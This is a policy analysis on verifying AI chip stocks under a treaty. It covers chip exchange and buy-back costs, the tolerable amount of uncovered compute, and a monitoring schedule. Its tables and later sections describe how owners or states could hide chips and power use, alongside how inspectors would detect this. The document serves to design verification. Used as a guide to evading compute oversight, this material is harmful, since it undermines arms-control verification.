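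Waiting to buy old chips might save a government money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that resale values can collapse when new supply outruns demand. But by then many chips may have passed to second or third owners, through marketplaces such as the one Compute Exchange opened for used H100s and A100s in July 2026. A government could instead announce a purchase price that falls every month, so that owners get more by selling early.

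### An example with 100,000 A100s

Suppose a government wants to move or retire 100,000 A100s, which together supply about 32,000 H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes a cluster of 9,600 A100s with an asking price of $59.7 million, or about $6,200 per chip, including processors and racks. A seller of smaller lots might hope for more. *The market behind AI hardware*, the website of the marketplace Stoa, shows a price of $9,490 for an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

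No compliant chips are on sale yet, so today's Blackwell chips serve as a proxy here. Each is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so 12,800 would match the old chips' capacity. Stoa lists a B200 without a server at $43,860. At the high end, HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026) gives a price of up to $6.5 million for a complete rack of 72 of the newer GB300 chips, or about $90,000 per chip.

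| | 100,000 A100s | 12,800 Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 32,000 H100-equivalents | 32,000 H100-equivalents |
| Market price | $620 million to $950 million | $560 million to $1.2 billion |
| Power for the chips alone | 40 megawatts | 15 megawatts |
| Racks | About 3,100 | About 180 |

The next table compares costs over five years. The figures include $200 per chip for transport, two weeks of lost rent at $1.30 an hour, and $100 per chip for destruction. They exclude monitoring equipment and assume that compliant chips need no permanent inspectors.

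| Option | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Monitor all the chips at one existing site | $5 million |
| Monitor them at 200 sites with 500 chips each | $1 billion |
| Move them to one declared site, with owners paying for hosting | About $70 million |
| Move them, with the government paying for hosting | $1.8 billion |
| Exchange them for equal capacity | $570 million to $1.2 billion |
| Buy them back without replacing them | $630 million to $960 million |

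If the chips are already together, monitoring is so cheap that nothing else comes close. If they are scattered, exchange costs less than monitoring them in place when the average number of chips per site, *n*, satisfies

*n* < *mT*/*p*

where *m* is the yearly cost of monitoring a site, *T* is the number of years, and *p* is the cost of exchanging one old chip. With *m* at $1 million, *T* at 5 and *p* between $5,700 and $11,700, the limit is between about 430 and 875 chips per site.

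Moving scattered chips is cheaper still if their owners will pay for hosting. If the government has to pay, exchanging them for new ones becomes cheaper after about 20 months at the low price for new chips, or 40 months at the high price. For the university with 50 A100s, five years of monitoring would cost $5 million, and five years of government-paid hosting would cost about $900,000. An exchange would cost $285,000 to $585,000 and give the university six or seven new chips that it could keep on campus.

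The case for exchange is weaker for newer chips. Replacing an H100's capacity costs at least $17,500, so exchange costs less than monitoring only at sites with fewer than about 285 H100s.

Factories could make replacements for old chips quickly. At the September 2026 rate, they produce 32,000 H100-equivalents in about seven and a half hours, and could replace every A100 in the world in under four days. But customers usually reserve that output well ahead. Earlier in 2026, SemiAnalysis found that they had booked all the capacity coming online until August or September. An exchange of old chips for new ones would need priority over those orders, and governments would have to compensate the buyers they displaced.

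### How an exchange can add capacity

In the example, the exchange leaves total capacity unchanged because the government hands over only 12,800 new chips. Handing over more would increase total capacity, even if every old chip were destroyed.

| What the owner of 100,000 A100s receives | New chips | Capacity afterwards, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal computing capacity | 12,800 | 32,000 |
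| Equal market value, at Stoa's prices | 21,600 | 54,000 |
| Enough chips to use the same power | 33,000 | 83,000 |
| One new chip for each old one | 100,000 | 250,000 |

Owners would probably ask for new chips of equal value, which would raise their computing capacity by about 70%. Even if they accepted equal computing capacity, the exchange would free 25 megawatts of power, and they could buy more new chips to use it.

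Adding capacity this way may be acceptable if the agreement only requires that chips be verifiable, since all the new chips would be. It defeats the purpose if the agreement is meant to limit total computing. Article VI of the draft treaty therefore allows a cap on annual chip production, with room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. The notes to the earlier version discuss a stricter option, banning all new AI chips if nobody can monitor production. *If Anyone Builds It* favors letting production continue because of the benefits. A ban would also make it impossible to exchange old chips for new ones.

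### How cheating would show

Each option gives a dishonest owner a different way to keep working chips.

| Option | How an owner could cheat | What inspectors would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips | Send dummy boards with copied labels and keep the real chips | Boards that fail the test, or report a serial number that differs from the label |
| Exempting small clusters | Split 160 H100s into ten groups of 16 | Sales records that show one buyer, and groups with linked owners |
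| Unpowered storage | Reconnect the chips between visits | Broken seals, heat, or unexplained electricity use |
| Buy-back | Hand in dead chips bought from repair shops and sell the working ones | An unusual share of broken chips, or serial numbers that belong to someone else |
| Exchange | Take the new chips and secretly resell the old ones | A "destroyed" chip that later turns up for repair or asks for a firmware update |

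Inspectors have time to test every chip before destroying it. If each eight-chip server takes ten minutes, ten test benches working around the clock could test 100,000 chips in about nine days. A random sample would be enough to show that dummy boards were common, but testing every chip also identifies which ones are missing.

Failure rates are weaker evidence. At the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate, an owner of 10,000 A100s might have about 200 dead ones after five years. An owner who hands in 1,000 dead chips may just have run them hard or cooled them badly. Inspectors should ask for repair records and check whether the serial numbers on the dead boards match those of the boards the manufacturer sold to that owner.

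Serial numbers are most informative when the same number appears on two chips. If a chip at a declared site in Ohio has the same number as one in a repair shop in Shenzhen, at least one of the two numbers is false. The manufacturer can help establish which, but only if repair shops report the numbers they see, and shops that handle smuggled chips have little reason to do so.

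## How much uncovered computing an agreement could tolerate

Some chips will never turn up in a repair shop or anywhere else that inspectors can see. A rival will want to know what somebody could do with the residual gap, the capacity still unverified after all the agreed measures. Negotiators will be tempted to express the gap as a percentage instead, because 99% coverage sounds almost complete.

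### What a gap could train

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and a large training job might use 40% of that. Over a year, one chip therefore performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations

A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 8,000 H100s running for a year. That is 0.04% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

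| Gap, as a share of 20 million | H100-equivalents | Operations in a year | Runs of 10²⁶ in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 8,000 | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 or 3 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 25 |
| 5% | 1 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 126 |

Training in an 8-bit format, which the H100 handles twice as fast, could halve the number of chips.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is enough to produce a very capable model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the size of the company's training runs. Anthropic once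 called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. About 800 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year.

The strongest models probably needed more. In a discussion of the disclosure on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 used around 3 × 10²⁶, which would take 24,000 H100s running for a year, or 0.12% of the 20 million.

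A developer also runs many experiments before the final training run. If those experiments used four times as much computing as a final run of 10²⁶ operations, the whole project would need 40,000 chips for a year. That is still only 0.2% of the stock of chips, and a group that copied published methods could skip many of the experiments.

### Keeping a lead or blocking a capability

Whether such a gap is tolerable depends on what the agreement is for. Some agreements would aim to stop a cheater from overtaking the developers that inspectors monitor. The size of the gap relative to those developers is then what counts. If a leading developer has *F* chips, a hidden group has *H*, and the leader's computing grows by a factor *r* each year, the hidden group is behind by

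ln(*F*/*H*) / ln(*r*)

years. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Against a developer of that size growing 2.5-fold a year, a hidden group with 200,000 would be about 2.3 years behind. After two more years without new hidden chips, it would be 4.3 years behind. (This assumes that both have equally good algorithms and spend the same share of their chips on training.) A party that only wants to stay ahead could accept a 1% gap on those terms.

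This reasoning fails if the agreement also stops the leaders from advancing. With *r* at 1, the hidden group no longer falls behind, and its 200,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about five months. A pause can therefore tolerate much less uncovered computing than an agreement that lets monitored developers keep growing.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* tries to use this difference. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Monitored computing keeps growing, so a hidden project falls further and further behind. In one branch, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million. That is only 0.25% of the total, but it could perform 6 × 10²⁷ operations a year.

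backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures are bad news for this plan, because publishing better algorithms is safe only if inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concludes that a pause couldn't last as long as the scenario's authors hoped. Nesov is less worried, since the answer depends on how much computing the truly dangerous capabilities require, and nobody has established that. Still, it would be imprudent to assume that they require far more than today's best models.

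Other agreements would aim to keep everyone below a fixed capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon. If 8,000 chips are enough to reach that capability, they are enough whether the rest of the world has 20 million chips or 2 billion.

### Better algorithms make the same gap more dangerous

The number of chips needed for a fixed capability also falls over time. If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, a run that takes *N* chips today takes *N*/*a*ᵗ chips after *t* years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated *a* at about six. MIRI's draft treaty cited an estimate of three.

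A treaty that restricted AI research would presumably slow this down. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes a rate of 50% a year under such a treaty.

| H100s needed for a year to match a 10²⁶ run of today | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 8,000 | 5,300 | 3,500 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
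| Threefold | 8,000 | 2,600 | 880 | 290 | 100 |
| Sixfold | 8,000 | 1,300 | 220 | 40 | 6 |

The figure of six H100s at the bottom right of the table isn't a forecast. Six H100s have only 480 gigabytes of memory, and nobody knows whether sixfold gains can continue for four years or apply equally to every capability. But even in the middle row, work that now needs a large data centre would fit on a university cluster within four years. McCandlish expects progress could speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

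An agreement meant to block a capability therefore has to either restrict research on algorithms, which is hard to verify, or lower its computing threshold every year and look for ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten found that as thresholds fall, monitoring known sites and tracking new chips remain workable, while finding hidden capacity is the first task to become intractable. Small facilities look like ordinary buildings, employ few people and leave little paperwork.

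Limits based on a model's measured ability wouldn't close this gap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such limits could catch an efficient model that falls below a computing threshold, but only if the developer lets someone measure the model.

### What it takes to use hidden chips

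The calculations so far assume that one organisation owns all the uncovered chips. Many of them would instead be in forgotten servers, missing from records, or in small clusters with unconnected owners. If each owner had 250 chips, someone would have to buy out 32 owners to collect 8,000 H100s. Planners should therefore estimate the largest number of chips that one actor could gather, as well as the total.

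That actor would then need electricity. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, or roughly 1.6 kilowatts each. A cluster of 8,000 would draw 13 megawatts, and satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts. But the actor could stay below that level by using 4,000 chips for two years, which would draw 6.5 megawatts. Running 200,000 uncovered chips without exceeding that level would take at least 33 sites, each with no more than about 6,000 chips.

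Waiting longer has limits too. A very long run loses its point when somebody could start later, with better methods, and finish first. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

*T* = 1 / (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. With slow growth under a strict treaty (6%, 50% and 3% respectively), *T* is about two years. If hardware price-performance grew 37% a year and algorithmic efficiency 200%, *T* would be under nine months, even with no growth in spending.

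A larger hidden site would need to be near a business whose electricity use could plausibly mask its own. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ operations in two years would take 32 megawatts and about 20,000 H100s running continuously, or about 40,000 H100s at 40% use. If the cheater hides the load behind a factory's meter, and anything above a fifth of the factory's consumption looks suspicious, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are big enough. These include refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and inspectors could visit them all.

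The cheater would have far more places to hide chips if it used small sites. It could split 8,000 chips into 500 groups of 16, each using about as much electricity as 20 American households. Low-communication training would let the groups train one model together, but each group would have to hold a full copy, so the memory limit in MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the model's size. To match a larger model's ability, the cheater would have to train the smaller model on more data, which takes more computing.

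Utilities have found loads of this size before. According to Parshall, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, at some 4,000 sites that probably drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each branch of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A group of 16 chips on its own meter would also stand out because it runs day and night. In one sample of 796 buildings, fewer than 1% of the larger users had such a steady load.

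The more sites a cheater uses, the more likely it is that at least one will be discovered. If each of 500 sites independently had a 1% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. At 0.1% per site, however, it would be 61%. Parshall finds that in many scenarios, inspectors could find at least one of a network's sites with roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes.

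Parshall's method is aimed mainly at wealthy private actors. A government that wanted to hide chips could tell its power company to falsify the records, or generate the electricity off the grid, which the analysis leaves out. It could also build underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only at great cost and with a high risk that satellites would detect the cable-laying ships. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain and could pass for mines during construction.

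Any hidden project also needs engineers who keep quiet. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and consider them the most readily available because they need no new technology. If each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 100 people but only 33% with 20. A government would also pick loyal staff and threaten the rest, so Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these layers unclear. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, a scale well above the 220 chips in the table of algorithmic gains.

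### The case for accepting a gap

Closing the last 1% would be expensive and take time. If 200,000 H100s sat in clusters of 500, inspectors would have 400 more sites to watch, which would cost about $400 million a year at $1 million per site. At the September 2026 rate, each month of delay would add about eight times as much legacy capacity as a 1% gap in the stock, though most of it would go to owners that inspectors can find.

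Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) uses the history of nuclear verification to argue that good verification avoids worst-case thinking and planning. A small gap in coverage may be tolerable if a cheater would need several things to go right, such as gathering the chips, powering them, keeping the staff quiet and finishing before anyone notices. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if no new chips can escape monitoring, inspectors have to find hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the gap, measured in H100-equivalents, can only shrink.

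Most proposals already exempt some computing. Shavit's 2023 scheme targets large numbers of specialised chips and exempts consumer devices. Scher and Thiergart consider excluding data centres with only a few AI chips. Explicit exemptions have an advantage over accidental gaps because the parties know roughly how much computing is exempt and can cap the total.

Arms control has a well-known example of a deliberate gap. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, Washington and Moscow disagreed over how many on-site inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests would require. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer, they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where tests were hardest to verify. Radioactive fallout fell sharply, but both countries went on testing underground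 for more than 25 years. This precedent suggests that parties will make full use of whatever an agreement leaves out.

### The case against

Nobody can be sure how much computing is uncovered, because the error in estimates of chip production can be larger than the uncovered amount. Governments might agree to tolerate 1% uncovered computing when the true figure is 5%.

A university that forgot to register a server will usually do so when asked. Chips that remain undeclared after an amnesty and two years of searching are more likely to belong to somebody with a reason to hide them. As inspectors resolve the easy cases, the amount of undeclared computing falls, but a larger share of it belongs to owners who are hiding it deliberately.

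Exemptions also change how people cheat. Scher and Thiergart expect that without restrictions, large training runs would take place in a few big data centres, whereas a ban would push violators towards many small ones. An exemption that looks harmless given how developers train today could therefore become the preferred way to do a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres if the likely cheater is a well-resourced state.

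A single violation may be enough to defeat an agreement, because whoever trains a dangerous model can copy it in minutes, and destroying the chips afterwards doesn't delete the copies. A hidden group could also start with stolen or openly published weights and add the forbidden ability with a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model.

These objections are much stronger against an agreement that tries to block a capability. Leaving about 1% of computing uncovered seems acceptable in an agreement that only protects a lead, as long as monitored computing keeps growing. An agreement that blocks capabilities near today's frontier can't tolerate even 0.1% if a single actor could gather it, unless the parties trust power monitoring and intelligence to find the resulting cluster within months.

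### The dispute over existing fissile material

Diplomats have argued for decades about whether a ban on making something should also cover what countries already have. In 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material (highly enriched uranium and plutonium) for nuclear weapons. In 1995, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a negotiating mandate that mentioned only production, though delegations could still raise the question of existing stocks.

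Pakistan has insisted that the treaty should cover existing stocks, because a ban on new production alone would lock in India's larger supply. India and the main nuclear powers have resisted. The conference works by consensus, so one country can block the talks, as Pakistan did after a brief breakthrough in 2009. There was still no treaty thirty years after the mandate.

China could object to exempting legacy AI chips, as Pakistan has objected to exempting existing stocks of fissile material, because the exemption would preserve a rival's lead. If the United States has 72% of 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 10%, exempting all legacy chips would leave 14.4 million uncovered in the United States and 2 million in China. Even if each country could leave only 1% of its total uncovered, the United States would be allowed 144,000 and China 20,000.

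| Tolerance | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All legacy chips exempt | 14.4 million | 2 million |
| 1% of each country's capacity | 144,000 | 20,000 |
| The same number for each | 50,000 (0.35%) | 50,000 (2.5%) |

Allowing each country the same number of uncovered chips is easier to defend if the aim is to block a capability, since 50,000 chips can do the same harm in either country. American negotiators would reply that they have seven times as much capacity to account for and would need to be far more thorough to meet the same limit.

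The fissile material talks also show the danger of refusing to accept any gap. While diplomats argued over existing stocks, India and Pakistan kept producing new material. Delaying a chip agreement until there is a perfect inventory would carry the same risk, and the stock of chips grows much faster. A compromise might stop uncontrolled additions at once and set dates by which each side must bring its existing chips under monitoring.

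### An illustrative schedule for 20 million H100-equivalents

The following schedule gives each group of chips a treatment, a deadline and a failure rate. The group sizes roughly match the estimates for the end of 2025, but the failure rates are assumptions.

| Group | H100-equivalents | Treatment | Complete after | Share missed | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Blackwell, large declared owners | 11 million | Update | 1 year | 2% | 220,000 |
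| TPUs, Ascends and others, large declared owners | 6 million | Retrofit | 2 years | 1% | 60,000 |
| Newer chips, small owners | 1.7 million | Relocate | 2 years | 10% | 170,000 |
| A100s and older, small owners | 0.3 million | Retire | 1 year | 10% | 30,000 |
| Undeclared chips | 1 million | None until traced | – | 100% | 1 million |
| Total | 20 million | | | 7.4% | 1.48 million |

The million undeclared chips consist of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled into China, plus a guess of 340,000 lost or hidden elsewhere. About 9 million H100-equivalents would still be uncovered after the first year, mostly because the retrofits take longer than that, and 1.48 million after the second. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, those 1.48 million would be 1.2% of the total, but they could still perform 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for 186 runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

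The schedule counts a chip as covered once it is updated, but inspectors would also want network hardware where the links between chips are unprotected. It also assumes that nobody finds a serious flaw in Blackwell chips. Such a flaw would add at least 8 million H100-equivalents to the gap.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Range | Uncovered after two years |
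|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.1 to 2.4 million |
| Updates that owners fail to install | 0.5% to 5% | 1.3 to 1.8 million |
| Chips that retrofits miss | 0% to 5% | 1.4 to 1.7 million |
| Chips that escape relocation | 5% to 20% | 1.4 to 1.7 million |
| Chips that escape retirement | 5% to 20% | About 1.5 million |

The size of the gap depends most on the number of undeclared chips. Carrying out all four treatments perfectly would remove 480,000 H100-equivalents from it, while an amnesty that brought in half the undeclared chips would remove 500,000. A planner with a limited budget should probably spend the next dollar on tracing chips and rewarding owners who come forward.

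If the aim is to block a fixed capability, algorithmic progress matters more than anything in the table. The smuggling estimates change the size of the gap by a factor of about two. Over the same two years, the difference between 1.5-fold and sixfold annual efficiency gains changes what the computing in the gap can do by a factor of 16. The remaining 1.48 million H100-equivalents could do what 3.3 million can do with today's methods if gains are 1.5-fold, or what 53 million can do if they are sixfold. The larger figure exceeds the world's entire stock in September 2026.
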